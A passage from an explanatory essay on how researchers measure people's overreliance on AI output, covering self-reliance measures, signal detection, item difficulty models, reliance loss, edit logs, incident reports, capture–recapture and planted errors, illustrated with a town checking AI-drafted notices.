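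For Ben's notice, it isn't clear what working alone would mean. If he had written the notice himself, he might have looked up the date or left it out. If he had instead checked a colleague's draft with the same mistake, the town would learn how well he proofreads but not what he would have written. Whichever baseline the town chose, A − B would combine every effect of the AI, including less careful checking (a lower D) and more deference (a higher r).

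### Asking for an answer before showing the AI's

Researchers can use each person as their own baseline by asking them for an answer before and after showing them the AI's answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) uses two measures of this kind, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023.

*Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they are wrong at first and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they are right at first and the AI is wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. Overreliance is 100% minus relative self-reliance.

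Suppose the town asks 100 staff when the bridge opened, then shows them an AI answer of 1932 and asks again.

| First answer | People | Final answer is 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 (correct) | 40 | 10 |
| 1932 (the AI's mistake) | 25 | 25 |
| Some other wrong year | 35 | 30 |

Thirty of the 40 people who were right at first kept their answers, so relative self-reliance is 75% and overreliance is 25%. But 65 of the 100 people ended up with the AI's wrong date. Most of them were wrong at first, so neither measure includes them.

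There is a good reason to leave out the 25 people who had already written 1932. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the advice, because the person may simply have agreed with it. The 30 who switched to 1932 from another wrong year did rely on the AI, but the measures miss this because they classify answers only as right or wrong. Casolin and colleagues also describe a scheme that labels all 55 cases "detrimental reliance", although the AI may have made no difference to the 25 who had already written 1932.

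Shared mistakes are common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews. The AI was wrong in about 23% of cases. The person was initially right in about 13% of cases where the AI was wrong, measured as a share of all cases, and both were wrong in the remaining 10%. Relative self-reliance excludes these shared mistakes, which are about two in five of the AI's errors. People kept their correct answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed, so overreliance by this measure is 20%. If people always stuck to a mistake they shared with the AI, as Berger and colleagues assume, the usual measure, the share of all wrong AI advice that people accept, would be about 55%.

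Even the 20% may be lower than it would be in ordinary use. Berger and colleagues also looked at how a second person judged the same kind of case without seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the AI 53% of the time. So people who had already answered correctly switched to the wrong answer far less often than others chose it on their own. Those who answered correctly may have known more, but people also seem reluctant to change an answer they have given. When they disagreed with the AI and it was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people decide before seeing the advice reduced overreliance, so asking for an answer first to measure overreliance may also reduce it.

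Subtle errors leave fewer answers for measuring relative self-reliance, because few people start with the right answer. In the study by Xu and colleagues, only about 44 of the 228 unaided answers were correct on questions that the model got wrong. A study of that size would have to base the measure on those few answers, from people who were unusually knowledgeable or lucky.

Researchers can leave a gap between people's own answers and their answers with the AI, to make them less attached to the first. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, experts estimated tumour cells on their own and then with the AI two weeks later. They gave up a correct assessment in 38 cases. The 7% rate of automation bias is the share of all the aided estimates that these cases make up, so it depends on how often the AI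 was wrong. Suppose the AI was wrong on five of the 20 images, and 100 of the experts' 140 initial estimates for those five were right. The overreliance rate would then be 38 out of 100, or 38%.

Random variation between the two estimates can also look like overreliance. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, so an expert who said 27% at first and 24% with the AI two weeks later could seem to have given in to the AI when they had merely been inconsistent. To see how often this happens, researchers could have some experts repeat the task without the AI.

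For numerical answers, Rosbach and colleagues describe a finer measure, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If Anna first writes 1937, sees the AI's 1932 and settles on 1935, the weight is 0.4. If she had first written 1932 herself, the formula would divide by zero, so it has the same problem with mistakes that she and the AI share.

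None of these measures works when the AI writes the first draft, as it did for Anna and Ben. Neither had given an opening date before reading the one in the draft. The town could ask them for the date beforehand, but that would draw their attention to it, and the town wanted to see whether they would check it unprompted. If it asked other staff instead, it would be using an unaided baseline again.

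### Signal detection

Peh and colleagues recommend signal detection theory, which treats an error as a signal that people have to pick out. It separates people's ability to recognise errors from their readiness to flag output. H is the share of wrong outputs that people flag, and F is the share of correct outputs that they flag.

The theory assumes that each output strikes the reader as more or less suspicious. Correct outputs vary in how suspicious they seem, following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Wrong outputs follow the same curve, but further up the scale. The reader flags everything above some threshold. Then

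d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The first formula gives the distance between the two curves, which is how well people can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The second gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that people are reluctant to flag.

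| | H | F | d′ | c | Threshold, −z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle errors | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| Obvious errors | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 1.28 |
| Subtle errors, more suspicious staff | 0.57 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

A change in c alone doesn't show a change in trust. When the errors become obvious, c falls from 0.77 to 0.22, as it could if staff trusted the AI less, but they still flag 10% of correct notices, so their threshold is still 1.28. The fall in c comes from the midpoint, which moves from 0.51 to 1.06 because the obvious errors lie further up the scale. In the bottom row, staff have become readier to flag. They flag twice as many correct notices, and their threshold drops to 0.84, but they are no better at telling wrong notices from correct ones.

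The same thing happens with real data. In *EduPanel*, experts objected to 10% of correct ratings, 29% of ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. These rates give a c of 0.92 for the smaller errors and 0.58 for the larger ones, although the same experts were reviewing the same system and had no reason to trust it more in one case than in the other.

Comparing thresholds is safer, provided that the correct outputs are the same in each condition. A confusing correct item, like the BlackBerry table in the emissions experiment, can raise F, the share of correct outputs that people flag, without anyone becoming more suspicious. If someone flags none of 15 correct notices, z(F) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of notices, which gives an F of 0.5/16, or about 3%.

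A more basic limitation is that data on what people accept or reject cannot distinguish those who miss an error from those who notice it but defer to the AI. Suppose staff suspect 80% of the wrong notices and 20% of the correct ones, but act on only half of their suspicions because they assume the AI knows better. They reject 40% of the wrong notices and 10% of the correct ones, as in the top row of the table. Their suspicions have a d′ of 1.68, but a researcher would calculate 1.03 from their rejections and might train them to spot errors, when they mainly need to trust their suspicions.

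Berger and colleagues treat correct advice, rather than errors, as the signal in signal detection. They count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, and they consider only cases where the person and the AI disagree. A positive c in their model means that people tend to reject the AI's advice, whereas with errors as the signal it means that people tend to accept its output. Readers comparing studies need to check which version each one uses.

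With average rates of 34% for following correct advice and 20% for following wrong advice, the formulas give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. So people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take advice, even though the AI was usually right. Berger and colleagues reach the same conclusions by analyzing the datasets separately. The model covers only disagreements, so it leaves out mistakes that people share with the AI.

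### Allowing for the difficulty of each error

Signal detection gives one d′ for a whole set of errors, even if some are much harder to notice than others. To allow for each error separately, researchers can borrow a model that educational testers use for exam questions, the Rasch model:

logit P(notice) = ability − difficulty

where P(notice) is the chance that a particular person notices a particular error, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[P/(1 − P)]. Someone whose ability equals an error's difficulty has a 50% chance of noticing it. If the error is one unit harder, the chance falls to 27%, and if it is one unit easier, it rises to 73%.

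This would be useful to the town if it compared real drafts, because the assistant and the staff make different mistakes. Suppose a separate group of staff, who see no labels, notice 27% of the assistant's errors and 50% of the colleagues' errors. If a typical member of staff has an ability of 0, the assistant's errors have a difficulty of about 1 and the colleagues' errors a difficulty of 0. In the main experiment, staff notice 27% of the errors in drafts labelled as AI-written and 60% of those in drafts labelled as a colleague's, a gap of about 1.4 on the logit scale. The difference in difficulty accounts for about 1.0 of this, which leaves about 0.4 for the labels. Staff look a bit harder at colleagues' drafts, but most of the 33-point gap arises because the assistant's errors are harder to notice.

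The town has to estimate how hard the errors are to catch using people outside the main experiment, for the same reason that researchers shouldn't define subtle errors by the misses they want to explain. If it used the staff in the experiment, and the AI label made them miss more errors, the assistant's errors would look harder to catch than they are. Adjusting for difficulty would then remove the label's effect from the comparison.

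The separate group also has to be large enough to estimate difficulty precisely. If 30% of 90 people notice an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 21% to 40%, which is almost a full unit of difficulty. The group must also resemble the people in the experiment, because the model assumes that everyone finds the same errors hard. That is often false for AI output. A local historian would catch the bridge's date more easily than a subtle grammatical slip, but Ben would catch the slip more easily, so no single difficulty value for the date would fit both of them.

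Full models of this kind seem to be rare in research on reliance, but some studies use parts of them. In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues included a separate term for each question and each participant, so that an unusually hard question or able person would not distort the results. They estimated these terms from the experiment's own data, which is reasonable when every group answers the same questions. But they modeled whether the final answer was right, not whether anyone noticed an error.

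Jain and colleagues' model of overreliance included a term for each participant but none for each sentence. The fact-checker was wrong about roughly 111 of the 280 sentences. If it misled people badly on a few of those and hardly at all on the rest, a different 111 sentences could give quite a different average effect, and the model would understate that uncertainty. Letting the fact-checker's effect vary by sentence would avoid this.

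### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

These adjustments all compare people with other people or with themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* instead compares them with the best anyone could have done, in order to separate following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose staff and the assistant disagree about 100 dates, and one side is right each time. The assistant cites a source for 60 of its dates, and 90% of these are right. It cites nothing for the other 40, and 20% of these are right. Staff follow it on 50 of the sourced dates and 20 of the unsourced ones.

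| Strategy | Correct dates |
|---|---|
| Always follow the assistant (better than always following staff) | 62 |
| Follow it on all 60 sourced dates and no others | 86 |
| Follow it 70 times, in the best cases | 80 |
| What staff did: follow it 70 times, including 20 unsourced dates | 66 |

An ideal decision-maker would get 86 dates right, 24 more than someone who always followed the assistant, so staff could gain up to 24 correct dates by combining the two sources well. Staff who follow the assistant 70 times instead of 60 get six fewer dates right, even if they choose the cases as well as possible. The framework calls this *reliance loss*, which here is 6/24, or 25%. Staff lost another 14 dates by following the assistant in the wrong cases, a *discrimination loss* of 14/24, or 58%. If the town simply persuaded staff to rely on the assistant less, they might also follow it less on the sourced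 dates and do no better.

The framework changes the interpretation of a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people overrely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. That fits the argument that a high acceptance rate can come mainly from failing to recognise errors, although discrimination loss also includes cases where people wrongly rejected good advice.

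The ideal decision-maker is a demanding standard because it uses everything on the screen and knows exactly what each detail implies about who is right. Missing a faint clue that could have exposed a wrong date counts as discrimination loss, even if no real person would have spotted it. The standard is also hard to calculate when every case is different. The main version of the method then in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the right answer to each case, which makes discrimination loss look large. The paper reports that its conclusions held when similar cases were grouped to avoid this.

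The losses also mean little when combining human and AI judgments can barely improve on the better of the two. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, the AI was so much better than the participants that an ideal decision-maker could hardly improve on always following it. The framework also leaves out mistakes that the person and the AI share, as relative self-reliance does, because it defines reliance only for cases where they disagree.

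### How many errors would a careful person miss?

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki applied the idea of an ideal standard to checking. They argued that even optimal monitoring of an automated system misses some failures, so a missed failure does not by itself show complacency. Researchers had often taken such misses as a sign of it. An operator with several instruments can look at only one at a time, so a brief fault on one may come and go while the operator is properly attending to another. To show complacency, researchers would have to show that the operator looked at an instrument less often than an optimal monitor would.

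The same reasoning applies to Ben's notices. Suppose each one contains ten facts, one of which is wrong, and he has time to look up three. If the error is equally likely to be in any of the ten, he will miss it 70% of the time whichever three he chooses, so his acceptance rate would be around 70% even if he weren't complacent. But if 60% of the assistant's errors are in the three dates, someone who always checked the dates would miss only 40%. If Ben still missed 70%, the extra 30 points would probably come from checking the wrong facts or too few of them.

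This comes closer than the other adjustments to the definition of overreliance as checking less than the situation warrants, but it needs the same information about error rates, the consequences of errors and checking time. Few people who check AI-written text have a standard as clear as the one in the life-support simulation, and they may not know how often the assistant is wrong. If Ben has missed most of his assistant's past errors and believes it is right 95% of the time, he may be checking about as much as a 95% accurate assistant would require, but too little for his less accurate one.

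### Which adjustment answers which question

Researchers who want to know whether people knowingly accept errors need to record who noticed them, because none of these adjustments measures r. For other questions, the choice depends on what they want to find out:

| Question | Adjustment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do people make more mistakes with the AI than they would alone? | Excess error, A − B, on items that the AI gets wrong | Whether they missed the errors or deferred, and whether gains on some items hide losses on others |
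| Do people give up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones? | Relative self-reliance | What happens when people share the AI's mistake, or when the AI writes the first draft |
| Are people better at spotting errors, or just readier to flag? | d′ together with the threshold, −z(F) | Whether people missed the errors they accepted |
| Do people notice fewer errors from one source because those errors are harder? | An item model, with difficulty estimated on a separate sample | Whether the same errors are hard for people with different knowledge |
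| Do people follow the AI too often, or in the wrong cases? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Whether a real person could have told the cases apart |
| Do people check less than they should? | Comparison with optimal checking | What counts as optimal when nobody knows the error rates or costs |

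## Estimating missed errors in everyday AI use

In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors or worked out the answers beforehand. When a town's staff use an assistant every day, nobody has marked its mistakes. The town has records only of the problems people noticed, such as corrections to drafts, complaints from readers and the occasional incident report. If a notice about a bridge gives the wrong date and nobody catches it, it looks the same in the town's files as a notice with the right date.

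These records also overrepresent errors that are easy to notice. Suppose the assistant makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones in a year, and readers complain about 20 of the obvious errors and two of the subtle ones. From the complaints, the town would conclude that ten in eleven of the assistant's errors were obvious. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. It tests AI agents on security flaws that one organisation already knew about from its own engineers, hired testers and outsiders who report flaws for a reward. Each of these sources tends to find certain kinds of flaw, so the test shows little about flaws they all miss.

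### What edit logs show

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York, where an AI drafted replies to patients' messages. The logs covered more than 55,000 messages over ten months, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Staff could start with the draft, write their own reply or use the usual reply screen. When they saw a draft, they started with it 19.4% of the time. Their median response time was 331 seconds when they started with the draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch.

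The 19.4% figure measures only which button these professionals pressed, so it does not rule out overreliance on the AI. They may have rewritten every sentence of a draft they started with, or repeated a mistake from a draft they read before starting from scratch. The AI also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, so many drafts went unused for reasons unrelated to their quality. The 24 seconds saved could come from less typing, less checking, or staff choosing drafts for simpler messages.

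Researchers can learn more by comparing the draft with the message the person sent. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of a hospital outside the English-speaking world, used a related measure of overlap. When physicians used more than a tenth of a draft, they kept about 86% of it on average. In *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, nurses at three hospitals in Taiwan revised between about 51% and 86% of AI-drafted handover notes, depending on the hospital, month and shift. At one hospital, they revised about two thirds of drafts on day shifts and at least 80% on overnight shifts. The overnight nurses may have checked more carefully, received worse drafts or had more to add.

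An unedited draft is just as ambiguous. The draft may have been correct. If it contained an error, the person may have checked carefully and still missed it, never read the draft, or noticed the error and deferred to the AI, as Anna did. Editing doesn't show that someone caught the error either, since some physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment changed a draft but left its mistake in.

Suppose the town's parks and roads departments each get 100 drafts. Both correct a wrong fact in five, change the style of another 15 and send 80 unedited, so their edit logs are identical. If five of the parks drafts and 25 of the roads drafts contained a wrong fact, the parks staff caught every mistake, while the roads staff sent out 20.

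Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions. This would help the town identify drafts that nobody checked, but not errors that people missed while checking.

### A comparison group in live work

A randomised trial can provide a comparison group, which logs lack. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. For a random two thirds, a chatbot interviewed the patient and wrote a report for the specialist, including a preliminary diagnosis. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report before seeing the patient. The researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes that specialists wrote after reading a report from notes they wrote without one. It did little better than chance, which Tao and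 colleagues consider compelling evidence that specialists were not directly adopting the AI's content.

The result is evidence against wholesale copying. But if specialists adopted a wrong diagnosis for one patient in 50, their notes as a whole would hardly change. Tao and colleagues also compared the reports with the specialists' notes on history, diagnosis and tests, and found disagreement in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. But if a specialist missed an error in a report and copied it, this comparison would show agreement.

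### Feedback and incident reports

Users often tell a chatbot that it got something wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted such remarks from real conversations. A model classified 47.9% of them as applying to anyone who asked the same question. The rest were more personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan.

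In their remarks, users often identified problems that AI models did not find on their own. When the researchers asked a large model to improve the criticised answers, it fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the user's remark and in 89% with it. These figures are rough because the automated scoring agreed only weakly with a human check. The same pattern appeared with planted errors, where the scoring was much more reliable.

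User feedback helps identify the kinds of mistakes an assistant makes, but it can't show how often people miss them, because someone who doesn't complain may be satisfied, may have given up, or may not have noticed anything wrong.

Incident databases are even more selective, since someone has to notice the error, connect it to an AI and report it. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models read the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database. All three models classified 147 of them (11%) as overreliance. In one well-known case of the kind they discuss, a court brief cited six cases that a language model had made up. Fake citations are unusually easy to expose, because anyone can try to look up the cases. If the brief had slightly misdescribed six real cases instead, it might never have been reported as an incident.

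The classification is also uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. The researcher agreed with the models on 26 of the 37 incidents they had labelled as overreliance, and found overreliance in 11 of the other 63. If those proportions held for the whole database, about 310 incidents would involve overreliance, more than twice the models' count. This estimate is rough, partly because the paper describes the sample as half labelled and half unlabelled, which doesn't match the 37. Ibrahim and colleagues consider their labels good enough to describe trends but not to support stronger claims. Even a real rise in reported incidents could mean that people were relying on AI more carelessly, using it more, or reporting its failures more often.

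### Checking a random sample again

The most direct way to find missed errors is to have an expert check a random sample of outputs, including those that nobody edited or complained about. Suppose the town sends 2,000 notices a year, and a local historian checks every fact in the original drafts of 200. Thirty drafts contain an error. Comparing them with the final notices shows that staff corrected 18 and sent out the other 12 uncorrected.

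The town now has an acceptance rate for real work of 40% (12 in 30), with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%. It can also estimate that about 70 to 200 of the year's notices went out with a mistake. It can't tell whether staff missed the 12 errors or knowingly let them through unless it asks staff while they still remember.

The sample has to be random because error rates can vary a lot with the material. *One note in three* found at least one verified error in 31.3% of 565 clinical notes that three commercial AI products wrote from recorded and scripted consultations. The rate ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% depending on where the consultations came from.

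The result also depends on what the reviewer counts as an error. In *One note in three*, an AI model proposed possible errors, and a panel of AI models, including the one that had proposed them, decided which to accept. In a sample of notes, 9.3% of the possible errors were accepted under a strict instruction to reject any that could defensibly be rejected, and 79.0% of the same ones were accepted under a lenient instruction. The town should therefore write down its standard before the historian starts, and use the same standard for notices written by people.

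The historian also shouldn't see a list of suspected errors. Two clinicians who checked the findings in *One note in three* judged 32 of the 33 accepted errors they saw to be genuine, but also all 13 of the rejected ones they saw. *One note in three* acknowledges that this result can't show whether the findings were accurate or the clinicians tended to accept whatever someone had flagged. Reviewers who see an AI's suggestions can overrely on them just as the original users can.

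Experts miss errors too, but researchers can estimate how many go unnoticed by inserting known errors and measuring the share that is found. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used this approach for an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The system flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. In a separate test, it found 60% of 90 deliberately inserted mistakes. If it finds real mistakes at the same rate, the 60 papers contain about 438 (263 divided by 0.60), of which it missed about 175.

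### Estimating from two reviewers

Researchers can also estimate how many errors reviewers missed without planting errors in the material, by having two people check it independently. The method is called *capture–recapture* because biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many in a second catch have marks.

Say the first reviewer finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same. The second reviewer has found a share m/n₁ of the errors that the first one found. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding all the others, n₂ is the same share of the total number of errors, N. So n₂/N = m/n₁, which gives

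N = n₁n₂/m

*Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) credits George Pólya with suggesting a formula for estimating the total number of errors in a text from what two proofreaders find. If one proofreader finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and they have 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. Together they have found 25 different errors, so they have probably both missed about five.

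The town could treat the staff member who edited a draft as one reviewer and the historian as the other, if the historian reviews the original draft without seeing the edits. Among the errors the historian finds, the share that staff also corrected, m/n₂, then estimates the share of all errors that staff correct.

### How subtle errors break the estimate

The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a set of drafts contains 20 plain errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 20 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of catching. On average, the reviewers would find:

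| | True number | Found by each reviewer | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain errors | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 20 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| All errors together | 40 | 18 | 13 | about 25 |

Together, the reviewers find 23 different errors. The estimated total is 25, so they appear to have missed only two, but they have actually missed 17, nearly all of them subtle. If one of the reviewers is the staff member, the town would estimate that staff correct 13 in 18 errors, or 72%, when the true figure is 45%.

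The estimate is too low because the reviewers agree mostly on the plain errors, and their agreement makes it look as if there is little left to find. If p is the chance that either reviewer catches a particular error, the estimate is roughly

N × (mean of p)² / mean of p²

which is less than N unless p is the same for every error. Here it is 40 × 0.45²/0.325, or about 25.

Estimating the plain and subtle errors separately would give the right answer on average, as the table shows. But with only 20 subtle errors, there is about a four in five chance that the reviewers find none in common, and then the formula divides by zero. The town would need about 1,000 subtle errors for the reviewers to find an expected ten in common.

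A better second reviewer improves the estimate more. If the historian catches 95% of the plain errors and 60% of the subtle ones, the historian finds 31 errors on average, 16.4 of which the staff member also finds. The estimated total rises to 34 errors, and the estimated share that staff correct falls to 53%.

### Evidence from software inspection

Software engineers have used this method for decades to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested it on eight inspections by NASA professionals of requirements documents with a known number of defects. The estimates were usually too low. With four or five inspectors, the best models were those that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others, and their typical error was between 5% and 16%.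 None of the models was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and few offices would pay four people to check every notice in a sample.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that capture-recapture underestimated the remaining faults, and they improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. However, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) found theoretical limits to correcting estimates by the size of the error in past inspections, and its data confirmed those limits.

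False flags push the estimate the other way. If each reviewer in the example also reports five correct facts as errors, and the two sets don't overlap, the estimate becomes 23 × 23/13, or about 41, which is close to the true number only by luck. Someone therefore has to confirm every reported error. They also have to decide when two reports describe the same error, which can be hard. The 618 findings in *One note in three* came to about 265 distinct errors under one way of grouping them and between 352 and 529 under another.

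### Capture–recapture on AI output

Published uses of capture–recapture to count errors in AI-written work are hard to find, but the method has been applied to related problems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, using synthetic data. The paper cites VSAT, a project that uses capture–recapture to estimate the completeness of language models' security audits of web applications.

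Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, tried this two-list method on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released with the AI model Claude. They counted how often parts of the proof used one another, not errors, and one of their lists was a nearly complete index of those uses. The other came from a simple text search in which about 18% of the matches were false, and the resulting estimate was 1.22 times the true number. The false matches caused the overestimate. The search had found only 16% of the real uses, but this did not bias the estimate because the index was nearly complete.

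Using AI models as the reviewers would be cheap, but they may well miss the same errors. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents all endorsed a security flaw that did not exist, and that three agents working independently made identical mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model was worse at judging a correction when it could not have fixed the answer without the user's help. If two AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors as each other and as the AI that wrote the drafts, they will agree on most of what they find, and the estimate will be too low.

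Pairing a person with an AI can instead make the estimate too high. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers of research papers mostly flagged different paragraphs. If each finds 20 errors and only two are the same, the formula gives a total of 200 (20 × 20 / 2). There may be that many errors, or the two reviewers may be good at finding different kinds.

### Planting errors in live work

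The town could also plant errors in the drafts that staff handle every day. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to Harlan Mills, who proposed in 1972 giving software testers programs with artificial defects added. If the town plants 20 wrong facts and staff correct 12 of them, they have corrected 60%. If they also correct 30 real errors in the same period, the town can estimate that there were 50 real errors and staff missed 20.

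Planting errors to estimate how many real ones staff miss only works if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa and others that artificial defects are much easier to find. If staff correct 60% of the planted errors but only 30 of 100 real ones, the method would estimate that they missed 20 real errors, when they actually missed 70.

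Planting errors can also change the behaviour the town wants to measure. If the assistant gets 1% of notices wrong and the town plants errors in another 5%, staff will encounter mistakes six times as often as before and may start checking more carefully. Planting errors in one draft in 200 would mostly avoid this problem, but would yield only ten planted errors a year.

The main ethical problem is that someone may act on a planted error. The town would have to hold every altered notice and restore the correct fact before publication, whatever staff did with it. Even then, a member of staff could read the wrong date to a caller while the notice was on hold. Holding an AI-drafted message to a patient delays the reply, and a clinician might change a prescription because of the draft before sending anything. Planting errors is therefore hardest to justify where missed errors would do the most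 harm. The town could plant only harmless mistakes, such as a misspelt street name, but staff may be better or worse at noticing those than wrong dates.

Staff also have a reasonable claim to know about such tests. The town could announce them in general terms, reveal each planted error soon afterwards so that nobody blames the assistant for it, and agree not to use the results to discipline anyone. The announcement would probably make people more careful. If the tests were permanent, that extra care would become part of normal work, but the results would not measure how carefully staff checked before the announcement.

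Planting errors in the copies that the historian re-checks is much safer, since nobody will publish those copies. The town could then see how many errors the historian misses and adjust its estimate of how many mistakes staff let through.
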